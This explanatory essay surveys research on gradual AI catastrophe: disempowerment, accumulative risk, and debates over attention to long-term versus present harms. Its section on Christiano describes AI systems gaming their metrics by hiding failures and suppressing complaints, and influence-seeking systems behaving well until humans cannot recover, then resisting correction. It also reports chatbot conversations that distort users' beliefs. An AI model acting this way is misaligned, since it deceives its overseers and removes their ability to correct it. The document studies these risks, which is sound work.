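# Gradual AI catastrophe and the competition for attention between long-term risks and present harms

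## What would a gradual AI catastrophe be, and why does attention matter?

Researchers who study the long-term dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly written about a decisive path to catastrophe, in which a very capable system slips out of control and humanity suddenly loses its future. More recently, some have described a gradual path, in which AI causes human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control, through many smaller changes. Each change looks tolerable at the time, and people let it stand. Whether they keep accepting these changes depends partly on how much attention they pay to them. Other problems compete for that attention, including harm that AI does today and dangers that have little to do with AI, such as climate change.

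### Extinction and permanent loss of control

The umbrella term is existential risk. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced it, defines it in *Existential Risk* as a threat of either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) lists more concrete possibilities: extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and an inescapable dystopia in which civilisation continues but is "locked into a terrible form".

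Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects a definition based on extinction alone because it leaves out outcomes that analysts of existential risk fear at least as much. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) makes a similar point with an example. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and everyone dies. The eruption causes the extinction, but humanity had already lost most of what it stood to lose when the regime made rebellion impossible.

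Most accounts of the gradual path end in something like the locked-in regime, often without a tyrant. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them. It treats the permanent loss of that influence as an existential catastrophe even if people survive. It calls extinction a plausible further step, because people need a great deal of land, energy and material to live well and might no longer be able to secure them.

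Evidence that AI could wreck an economy does not establish that it would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and each of those claims needs its own argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people live scattered across the globe in very different circumstances, and that some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. The paper defines permanent disempowerment as humanity losing both its meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it, which could happen while people stayed alive and even prosperous.

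### What "gradual" can mean

The word covers three processes that can run at quite different speeds.

One meaning of "gradual" is slow progress in what AI can do. Kulveit and colleagues set their scenario in a world without sharp jumps in capability, mainly to show that AI can be dangerous without them. The mechanism they describe, in which organisations replace people with more competitive machines, would also work if progress were fast.

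In another version of gradual catastrophe, harm grows slowly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this accumulative risk, where smaller AI harms weaken society until a shock makes it collapse. Kasirzadeh compares it to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate. In this version, people are hurt before the collapse, and some of them presumably complain.

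The last is a slow loss of the ability to reverse course, which may hurt nobody for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage of "relative disempowerment" in which people grow richer in absolute terms while their share of economic decisions shrinks. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, distinguishes "transformative" from "prepotent" AI by whether people can reverse its effects. Transformative AI changes the world enormously, but people might still be able to stop or undo the change. With prepotent AI they can't, though they may still be able to steer it somewhat. A system can become prepotent after people have started using it, so they may lose control some time after its launch.

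People can lose control of an AI system slowly even when its capability grows fast. Suppose an insurance company buys an AI system that, within two years, goes from drafting letters to settling claims faster and more accurately than the staff. At first a clerk checks every decision. She almost never finds a mistake, so the company asks her to check one in ten, and later only those that customers dispute. It stops training claims handlers, and the old ones retire. Its rivals have done the same and cut their prices. Going back would now mean losing customers and hiring people with a skill that hardly anyone still has. Perhaps no customer was worse off at any point while the company was losing control.

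The elements of this example are all familiar. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of the science, uses the term "passive" loss of control for cases where people delegate important decisions and stop overseeing them. They may do this because the decisions are too opaque, complex or fast to follow, because they have come to trust the system, or because a competitor has already delegated. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) extends the pattern to whole economies and armed forces, with control lost through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". This extension is the contested part. A government can rescue or replace one insurer, but it's much less clear who would rescue an economy in which every firm and ministry had delegated its decisions in the same way.

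There is a little evidence that people hand over control gradually. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, examined millions of interactions, including sessions with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users gave it more autonomy as they gained experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. As they gained experience, users also interrupted the agent more often when something looked wrong, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. So they may have switched to a different, perhaps better, way of supervising it. The insurer's clerk also went from checking every decision to checking only some. To distinguish the two cases, we would need to know whether the person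 could still take over, which counts of approvals don't measure.

Sienicki and Sienicki write the relation between capability and control as a gap:

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

Here $C_{\text{AI}}$ is the ability of AI systems to do things that have serious consequences, and $C_{\text{control}}$ is the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems. If capability grows faster than control, the gap widens, even if control is improving. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula is shorthand. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against using it to judge the level of danger, since a widening gap may still leave a margin of safety and a constant gap may already be unsafe.

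These distinctions matter when reading official assessments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, found that AI systems at that time posed no immediate risk of loss of control. But its section on loss of control covers the "active" kind, where a system itself undermines oversight, and the report mostly leaves the passive kind to a separate discussion of human autonomy. The finding therefore doesn't cover the insurer's case. The report also says that the length of task AI agents can complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so "gradual" shouldn't be taken to mean that the technology is advancing slowly. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) listed gradual, systemic change among the ways people could lose control, and recommended research on it.

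### The point of no return

If reversibility is what counts, the important date is when people can no longer change the outcome. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo applies this idea to people who work on reducing AI risk. Their point of no return is the day they lose the ability to reduce that risk significantly, which might come years before any visible milestone, such as the deployment of a superhuman system.

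On the gradual path, "the day" is probably a simplification, because humanity may lose influence over years and be able to recover only some of it. Standard definitions of catastrophe don't fit this well. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as reserving "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event", which excludes events that are bad only in combination. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had earlier proposed a more flexible test, which defines an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value (the value of each possible future weighted by its probability). Under this test, if a world dictatorship arises with a slight chance of escape, and that chance later disappears, two catastrophes have occurred, one for each large loss. But the test still requires each event to cause a large loss. If humanity's prospects fell by half a percent of what remained in each of two hundred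 steps, no step would qualify, though about 63% of those prospects would be gone.

People living through the change would also struggle to say when it happened. Greaves notes that someone speaking shortly after an apparently permanent totalitarian takeover couldn't know for certain that it was permanent. Dependence like the insurer's is harder to spot than such a takeover, and people may not learn that they can't reverse it until they try.

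Problems often get noticed because of a focusing event, a sudden, visible event that moves a problem up the list of things that news media and governments deal with. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, made a similar point in 2023 when he said that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19". A focusing event can help against an existential risk only if it comes before the point of no return. On the decisive path, the first unmistakable event could be the catastrophe itself. The gradual path leaves more time for warnings, but people may see events such as a fraud and a round of redundancies as unrelated. The shock at the end of Kasirzadeh's scenario would get everyone's attention, but it might come too late for that attention to help much.

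The outcome therefore depends a good deal on whether people respond to the earlier signs. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that noticing would be enough, since firms that gain from replacing people can use their wealth to shape policy and opinion. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and omit the public resistance that has redirected earlier technologies.

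### Four kinds of attention

"Attention" in these debates can mean at least four things. Worry is how concerned people say they are in surveys. News coverage is the space and airtime that editors give to a problem. The political agenda is the short list of problems that a government is working on, which researchers can trace through hearings, bills and speeches. The fourth kind is the money that governments, companies and donors spend on a problem and the number of people they employ to work on it.

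One kind of attention can rise without the others. Someone can be very worried about AI and still vote based on food prices. A newspaper can run a week of stories about a danger that no parliamentary committee has time for. A few rich donors can build a research field that the public has never heard of. A ministry's budget won't change in response to this week's headlines, because it was fixed the year before.

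Different kinds of attention also have different limits. A front page has limited space and a legislative session has limited days, so a new item displaces something else, at least for that day or session. Budgets can grow. Whether people's capacity for worry is limited is a question for psychologists, and limits on legislative time don't settle it. Crowding out, a fall in what one problem receives because another receives more, could therefore happen in newspapers and nowhere else. It is also a causal claim, so it isn't established when one problem replaces another in the headlines, since the first may have lost coverage because it improved.

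### The 2023 statement on extinction

People in the AI debate make two opposing claims about attention. Some say urgent harms crowd out slow risks, because the latest scandal takes up the available time and dangers without a date never get discussed. Others say talk of extinction crowds out present harms, such as discrimination, fraud and job loss, because these look small next to the death of everyone.

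The dispute became widely public in mid-2023. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies "such as pandemics and nuclear war". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, signed it. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) records that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, though no leader of Meta did.

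Its organisers wanted to make extinction risk easier to discuss publicly. A short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), acknowledged that people were discussing many "important and urgent risks from AI" but found it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones. The launch post, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, expressed the hope of moving the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can raise in public without seeming eccentric. This problem resembles the displacement of slow risks by urgent harms, but it may have a different cause. People may keep quiet about extinction because they fear ridicule, and talking less about present harms such as fraud wouldn't remove that fear.

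The Center for AI Safety didn't ask anyone to neglect present harms, and its press release called it crucial to address the damage AI was already doing. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a reply by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers (three of the four at universities in Montreal and one at Google), argues that attention is still limited, because governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can't study everything, and funding follows whatever society declares a priority. Extinction has an unfair advantage in this competition if people weigh dangers by multiplying harm by probability and treat the harm of extinction as infinite, since it then outranks every other danger however unlikely it is. The researchers expected this to distort public understanding, research funding, corporate priorities and regulation, but they didn't measure any of these effects.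 The Center for AI Safety didn't show that urgent harms had kept extinction risk from getting attention, either.

Richards and colleagues also claim that prioritising existential risk may get in the way of dealing with known harms, but that "the converse is not true". They seem to base this asymmetry on their view that work on present problems, such as AI-powered manipulation or autonomous weapons, also blocks the routes by which a rogue system could kill everyone. This view is about which work is useful, and it could be right even if attention were plentiful. Finite attention can't explain the asymmetry, because an hour spent on biased software is also an hour not spent on preventing extinction.

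Their target is a rogue superintelligence, which belongs to the decisive path. The quarrel applies less clearly to the gradual path. If Kasirzadeh is right, the catastrophe is made up of present harms, so anyone who works on them is also working on the slow risk. Gradual disempowerment overlaps less with present harms, since few lists of those harms would include an AI system that settles claims well and cheaply.

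The statement compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war but not to climate change, although climate scientists were among the signatories. The omission is weak evidence that anyone ranked climate change lower, because the words "such as" mark the two risks as examples and the press release gave no reason for choosing them. Richards and colleagues included climate change in their reply, denying that extinction by AI belonged beside "climate change, nuclear war, and pandemic prevention". They also named climate change first among the issues outside AI that concern about extinction might distract people from.

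## How could AI lead to catastrophe without a single decisive event?

The insurer in the earlier example lost control because its claims system did the job well. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, gives an older account of the gradual path, which begins with systems that do well only on the measures people set for them.

### When measures drift from what people want

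Christiano starts from the difference between goals that people can measure quickly and goals that they can't. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is much harder to do by trial and error, because nobody quickly learns whether he chose well. Similarly, a reduction in reported crime is easier to measure than a reduction in actual crime. Machine learning, in which a system tries a huge number of strategies and keeps those that score best, will widen the gap in how well people can achieve the two kinds of goal.

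In one of his examples, a city sets its law enforcement AI systems to reduce complaints and raise the public's sense of security. At first, presumably, they do this by solving crimes. Later, the numbers improve faster if the systems hide failures and suppress complaints. People notice, correct the measure and ban the worst tricks, which works for a while. But as the systems grow more complex, correcting them becomes too hard for people to reason through, so people hand that job to AI as well, with another measurable target. By the time anyone attempts a large reform, millions of systems pursuing simple targets are working against it.

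Christiano expects companies, investors and legislatures to drift in similar ways, with people keeping their formal positions but losing their influence over where society is heading. He calls this "going out with a whimper". He doubts there would be any moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for a while and the abuses would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

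The second half of the essay describes a more violent ending. Training favours systems that perform well, and a system that sought influence for its own sake would perform well to gain it, so tests would have trouble telling it from an honest one. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. As long as people could recover from a mass failure of automated systems, influence-seeking ones would have a reason to behave. Once recovery became impossible, a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack could start a cascade of failures that left people facing powerful systems they couldn't get rid of. People might also lose control without a visible disaster, for example if military leaders gave an order and their automated forces ignored it.

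In the discussion below the essay, Christiano called its first half "misleading" because the "whimper" might seem quite brief to an onlooker. He also agreed with a commenter that robotic armies would take over soon afterwards, perhaps after about a year. He had focused on the earlier phase because people could still have changed the outcome then. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, he said they couldn't change it later because, after delegating work to about 100 billion AI "employees", they would have no other way of getting it done, and the AI systems could stop them from trying.

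Commenters questioned both halves of Christiano's essay. One expected the problem of bad measures to solve itself, since better AI could also help people reason better. Another argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose in a collapse, so they would have a motive to police each other. Christiano thought people would more likely than not solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe. He reasons from how training and institutions work and presents no measurements of how fast the drift would be.

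### When small harms add up

Kasirzadeh describes a catastrophe that could happen without any AI system having a hidden aim. She objects to Ord's view that an existential catastrophe must be a single decisive moment, because that view directs attention to a future superintelligence and away from the combined effect of lesser harms. Her alternative borrows from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another.

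The process has four stages. It begins with a local disturbance, such as a fault in one AI model or a successful disinformation campaign. The disturbance spreads through links between systems, much as one trading error can set off a chain of automated responses in a financial market. It then grows as other systems build on the flawed output and feed their own errors back. Finally, the whole system reaches a threshold where a small further push changes its behaviour abruptly. Unlike the decisive path, in which one superintelligence would reach almost every part of society, this process involves many ordinary systems that each weaken some part of it. As this damage accumulates, society becomes less able to correct itself.

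Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER" after the harms that come together in it:

- M is manipulation. Deepfakes and personally tailored propaganda fill public debate until rational discussion is nearly impossible.
- I is insecurity. Criminals break in through household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. People can no longer tell a real document, or a message from a relative, from a fake.
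- S and T are surveillance and the erosion of trust. Democracies adopt the monitoring methods of authoritarian states, and people censor themselves because somebody might be watching.
- E is economic destabilisation. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.
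- R is rights infringement, including routine breaches of privacy and discriminatory profiling.

In this scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order. Errors in AI systems spread to health care and communications, governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. If society had been in better shape beforehand, the same attack might have caused only a few terrible weeks.

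MISTER is a plausible story of worldwide breakdown, but its last step, the claim that the breakdown would be permanent, is the weakest and is mostly an assumption. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that soon disrupted life everywhere. That supports the claim that a collapse could be global, but it doesn't show that the survivors could never rebuild. The world economy was growing again the year after the pandemic began.

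### How much depends on recovery

Some invented numbers make the middle of this argument easier to check. Suppose a society's resilience, meaning its capacity to absorb shocks, starts at 100 points. Each year harm from AI removes 8 points and repair restores 5. A shock that costs 40 points would at first leave the society with 60. After 20 years, resilience has fallen to

$$100 - 20 \times (8 - 5) = 40$$

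and the same shock uses up all of it. An inquiry might well blame the shock, although it was no bigger than one that the society could once have survived.

If repair restores a fixed $r$ points a year, with $r$ below 8, the shock becomes fatal after $60/(8-r)$ years. The first four rows of the table vary $r$, and in the last two the amount of repair changes as resilience falls.

| Repair each year | Resilience after 20 years | First year in which a shock of 40 exhausts it |
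|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 100 | Never |
| 7 points | 80 | 60 |
| 5 points | 40 | 20 |
| 3 points | 0 | 12 |
| 5% of the resilience that remains | About 1 | 15 |
| 20% of the ground lost so far | About 60 | Never |

Small differences in repair matter a lot, since raising it from 5 points to 7 gives the society another 40 years. The fifth row is closest to what Kasirzadeh has in mind, because repair weakens along with everything else. It starts out exactly like the original example, but by year 20 almost no resilience is left and the society is about to fail even without a shock. In the last row, people do more repair as things get worse, and resilience settles at around 60 however long the harm continues. Jedlička's complaint that gradual scenarios leave out opposing feedback amounts to saying that this row is the more realistic one.

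So the argument depends mainly on whether repair strengthens or weakens as damage grows, and nobody has measured that for a whole society. Kasirzadeh lists modelling this feedback and finding early signs of a threshold among the open problems. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo (2026) tried to quantify a related process, the decay of human institutions once AI can do most of their work. The model assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity a year through erosion and 9% through disuse, and the time until the loss is irreversible depends on the safeguards in place. Sahoo took these rates from research on other subjects, including knowledge lost when firms outsource work (5–15%) and skills lost by people who rely on AI (10–15% a month). A loss of 10% a month compounds to about 72% a year, so the same research could support a far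 faster decline, and the model's dates reflect its assumptions more than evidence about institutions.

A system can lose resilience without much notice, as banking did. In a commentary on "survival stories" about AI, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh describes how banks reduced their cash reserves over decades of deregulation. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so early failures didn't lead to stricter rules, and the system withstood shocks until reserves had fallen below a tipping point. Small accidents may therefore be poor warnings of this kind of danger, because a society that is still resilient absorbs them. After the financial crisis, central banks made more use of stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh would like similar tests of how vulnerable social systems are to AI, but researchers still have to develop them.

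### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why large institutions serve people at all, a question the other accounts mostly pass over. Part of the answer is that people deliberately control institutions by voting and choosing what to buy. The rest is that institutions have always needed people to function. Employers have to offer terms that workers will accept, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. This second protection is easy to overlook because no society has yet had to do without it.

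In the economy, people begin to lose influence when AI can do most jobs better or more cheaply than they can. As with the insurer, competition forces even reluctant employers to replace workers with AI. Wages and the spending they support shrink, at least relative to the economy, so firms have less reason to care what ordinary people want. At first the disempowerment might be only relative. If the economy grew tenfold and ordinary people's share of all spending fell from the whole to a fifth, they could buy twice as much as before, but they would not control the other four-fifths of spending. If their share kept falling, they might eventually be able to buy less than before, and the disempowerment would become absolute.

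Culture has had a similar safeguard. Stories, beliefs and customs could spread only through people, so a belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems produce much of what people read and watch, and also provide advice and company, ideas can spread even if they don't keep people alive or productive. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is otherwise sceptical of the argument but calls this a great point.

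The state changes last in this account, though in practice it could change earlier. A government that collects most of its revenue from automated firms depends less on its citizens' work. If it also automates its administration, police and army, it depends less on their cooperation, and a general strike or mutiny would put far less pressure on it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which rely largely on income from resources such as oil and so have less reason to bargain with taxpayers. Elections could continue, with AI systems drafting the laws and advising the politicians who pass them.

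People who lose out in one of these areas normally turn to another for help. Workers whose wages collapse can vote for redistribution, and citizens with a bad government can organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that all these remedies would weaken together, with each change making the others harder to reverse. Firms that profit from automation would have more money for lobbying, and a government that relied on their taxes would be inclined to listen. Favourable laws would then speed up automation and reduce wages further. People who spent their days with AI systems might also come to think it natural, or even fair, for those systems to make more of the decisions.

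The same connections could also keep things as they are. People who still had money and votes could use them to protect their place in culture, and a culture that valued human control could restrain firms and governments. Links between the three areas explain why a decline might be hard to stop once it had begun, but not why it would begin. The argument made by Kulveit and colleagues therefore also depends on the competitive pressure to replace people being stronger than whatever holds it back.

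### What each account requires

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis includes a trigger by definition, but in the version of the resilience example where repair weakens, collapse might not need one. The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't need a trigger either, since people could lose the last of their influence on an uneventful day. Christiano's essay describes a scenario without a trigger in its first half and one that usually involves a trigger in its second.

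The accounts also differ in how capable AI has to become. Gradual disempowerment depends on AI that can replace people in most of the work that matters, including governing. Christiano's scenario requires AI that can out-reason the people trying to correct it. Kasirzadeh's requires much less, because its cyberattacks, fakes and surveillance could come from systems that are worse than people at most jobs, although she also imagines a great deal of automation. Vredenburgh argues that if AI progress stopped at some technical limit, the danger from a superintelligence would disappear, but widespread use of existing systems could still make society fragile.

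None of the three scenarios reaches extinction through its main mechanism. MISTER leads to wars and perhaps engineered diseases, but extinction would also require that no group of people survive and recover. Kulveit and colleagues describe permanent disempowerment, which leads to extinction only if people can then no longer secure what they need to live. In Christiano's "whimper", human values end up as one weak force among many, and people are killed only in the takeover that he expected to follow. Permanent disempowerment therefore follows more directly than extinction, at least in the last two scenarios.

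### Everyone, or everyone except the owners?

Several critics accept that most people could lose their influence but doubt that everyone would. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI does all the work, human wages disappear, but the machines still have owners, who by default are people. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition between easily copied workers might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax any surplus. Owners would also decide which culture to pay for. A few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies, and if they had truthful AI advisers, it's hard to see why they would compete so fiercely that they all lost power.

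The outcome the critique arrives at is extreme concentration of power among people. It allows that everyone could lose power even after developers had learned to make AI do what its users intend, but by a rough personal guess, this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI with the wrong goals.

Commenters on the website LessWrong made much the same objection to Kulveit and colleagues. One asked for a simple story, plausible at each step, in which power ended up with AI systems without dictators or shareholders taking it first. The commenter wanted to know, for instance, how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. A co-author replied that serious disempowerment was possible without any of the commenter's assumptions failing completely, and expected the one about AI rights to start to fail first. If AI systems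 could own property, for example, income would no longer have to flow to people.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to construct the missing story. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and the most profitable systems are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. People who use them come to believe that it's fine for AI to spend some resources on its own aims, because this belief justifies what they are already doing. Those who object use AI less and start fewer companies, so they fall behind. This story explains why owners might willingly give up control, but it requires AI to stay somewhat misaligned for years while people use millions of very capable systems to work on aligning it. The paper suggests that by then the problem would probably have become either much smaller or much worse.

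In another reply, from a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a co-author said that even AI representatives entirely loyal to the people they serve might fail at collective action problems, in which each party does what suits it and all of them end up worse off. For example, if neighbouring states in an arms race each had a superb AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might compete to make binding threats first. The co-author wasn't certain, and named the crux as whether such problems get easier or harder "as everyone gets smarter together", which neither side has an experiment to settle.

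The objection about owners is a good argument against the claim that *all* people would lose power, but it does less to show that the outcome would be acceptable. A world permanently owned by a few hundred people could still be the inescapable dystopia on Ord's list, and for people without shares it might differ little from a world where no one had power. The remedies would differ, though, because laws on ownership and taxation matter more if the power stays with people.

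Other critics dispute the argument's starting assumption or its judgement that losing power would be bad. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* argues that Kulveit and colleagues assume today's institutions are aligned enough with people for corrective feedback to work, and that if they have overestimated this alignment, the rest of their argument needs re-examining. Matthew Barnett suggested in a reply to them that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could even be good. The aristocracy lost influence during the Industrial Revolution and few people now regret it, although in that case the power went to other people.

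### Attempts to measure disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking the process through indicators such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the share of popular content it produces. A public dashboard, *Tracking AI Influence*, now collects such figures for the economy, culture and society. These figures can show that AI is doing more, but they can't show whether people could still take over from it. The counts of approvals for Claude Code have the same limitation.

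In April 2026, there were still no widely accepted metrics for the erosion of human decision-making, according to Moon and Boudreaux (2026) in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They propose metrics based on decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a matter if they agree. They would measure how these coalitions are distributed, how small one can be, and who belongs to the smallest ones.

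A committee of five that decides by majority shows how this works. Any three members can settle a question, and there are ten possible groups of three. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of those groups is all human. If they take a third, they can settle any question on their own, and the two remaining people need at least one AI vote to settle anything. The measure would reflect this change even if every vote so far had been unanimous.

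Moon and Boudreaux distinguish this route, in which AI gains decision-making power, from one in which the number of human decision-makers falls. AI can also control the agenda by determining which options reach the people who choose. In the model's formal end state, a single smallest coalition decides everything. This appears to describe a human dictator as well as an AI system, so the measure can't distinguish the two without information about who is in the coalition.

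A model for individuals appeared in August. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers one person who takes advice from an AI system and compares what she could have achieved alone with what she can expect to achieve as things actually go:

$$\text{Dis}_t = V^{\text{alone}} - \mathbb{E}[V_t]$$

Both values are measured against the goals she had at the start, so a positive result means the advice has left her worse off by her original standards. The model covers cases in which her goals stay the same but her power to pursue them without the adviser declines. It does not cover cases in which the adviser changes what she wants, which are left for later work.

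The largest set of real observations comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "situational disempowerment", in which a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their values. About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion of persecution. They found signs that a distortion had actually taken hold in 0.048% of conversations, and that users had acted against their values in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages drafted by Claude and later regretted it.

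These rates are low, but people have a great many conversations with chatbots. At 100 million a day, 0.076% would be 76,000. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, since someone who regrets following advice may never come back to say so. Moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favorably than average, so training models on user approval could make the problem worse.

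Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations that users had submitted feedback on between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential appeared to rise, particularly after May 2025. They don't know why, but different people may have started sending feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more.

This is evidence about individuals, and Sharma and colleagues describe the disempowerment in Kulveit's scenario as more permanent, structural and pervasive. They suggest the two could be connected through teams of people and AI that outcompete people working alone. If the people in these teams acted on distorted beliefs or borrowed values, more and more important work might stop reflecting what people want. They don't test this with their data. Their definition of disempowerment also leaves out the loss of skills that technology replaces, which matters a great deal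 in a gradual catastrophe. They don't count someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation as disempowered, because she still gets where she wants to go. But an insurer or a ministry that loses a skill may need it to take decisions back from AI.

Any index of human influence describes the present, but permanent disempowerment, as Sienicki and Sienicki define it, also depends on whether people could regain that influence. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and keep enough expertise and institutional knowledge to do it. The insurer could test this by switching off the claims system for a week and seeing whether anyone could still settle a claim.

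## Would anyone stop a gradual catastrophe in time?

An insurer that tests whether its staff could still settle claims has noticed the danger and has the means to act on it. People who fear a gradual catastrophe doubt that a whole society would manage the same. Kulveit and colleagues answer "Not necessarily" when they ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it.

### Six reasons to expect no response

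Their reasons, and those of other writers with similar fears, fit together as an argument with six premises:

1. No single step is alarming.
2. Each step benefits the people who take it.
3. People go on disputing whether the steps add up to a danger.
4. Anyone who stops loses ground to rivals who carry on.
5. Going back costs more every year.
6. The people who would object lose their means of putting pressure on anyone.

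The conclusion is that society passes the point of no return before anyone has managed to stop the process.

Prosperity could hide much of this. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a state that has automated much of its work and now has less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. A citizen who felt she had lost influence over it would struggle to name anything that had gone wrong. Individual choices would look good too, such as a lonely person's decision to talk to an AI companion that is always patient.

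Pressure from rivals affects both firms and countries. Employers pay taxes and social security contributions on human workers and must follow safety and minimum-wage rules, while AI systems bring few such costs. A country could give up some of AI's economic gains to keep people in charge, but if others didn't, the most powerful economies might end up being those where people had the least say. Restricting AI also means losing some of its benefits, and the greater the loss, the more a firm gains by getting around the restrictions.

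Going back to human workers can become harder even before AI is able to do their jobs. A student who expects AI to do the accounts by the time she qualifies will probably study something else, and an employer who expects the same will stop paying for training. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". It leaves fewer people who are good at the work, which makes AI look like the better choice.

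Even a sensible remedy can leave people with less leverage over their government. Suppose a government taxes the profits of automated firms and pays every citizen an income. Nobody goes hungry, but the government no longer needs its citizens' taxes, and it can now pressure them by threatening to withhold their payments.

The argument depends mostly on timing. All six premises could be true and the conclusion still false, because a society might act in the early years, when going back is easy and objectors still have influence. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that people who have handed decisions to AI may still have the right to take them back, something to replace the AI with, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

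### Three ways to fail

A society could fail to notice the danger, notice what was happening but not agree that it was dangerous, or agree and be unable to act. All three failures depend on two of the premises, that the steps toward catastrophe benefit someone and that they become hard to reverse. Nobody would take steps that benefited nobody, and if the steps stayed easy to reverse, a late response would be almost as good as an early one.

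For a catastrophe to go unnoticed, each step must also fail to alarm people. *Memetic Capture* (2026), a paper on AI and culture, argues that cultural disempowerment is "self-concealing". People judge their culture by preferences they got from it, so if AI slowly changed what they wanted, they might never feel that they had lost anything. Boycotts, public consultations and elections wouldn't help, since they all rely on somebody objecting. According to the paper, people could in principle recognise a loss of economic or political power. The claim may be too strong even for culture, because several generations live alongside each other and older people often object to the tastes of the young.

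When the evidence is disputed, people can notice changes without agreeing on what they mean, even if some steps alarm many of them. If a town loses half its office jobs, the workers may blame AI and the employers a weak economy, and both may be partly right. Jedlička, otherwise a critic of gradual scenarios, expects disagreement about AI to last because financial interests encourage people to believe what suits them, experts differ in background and ideology, and AI systems that seem to have intelligence or feelings provoke strong emotions.

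Even with clear evidence, people could agree on the need to act and still be unable to, either because of pressure from rivals or because they had lost leverage. Ten governments might all want to slow down but each be afraid to go first, or a whole population might want a change that its government no longer needed to grant.

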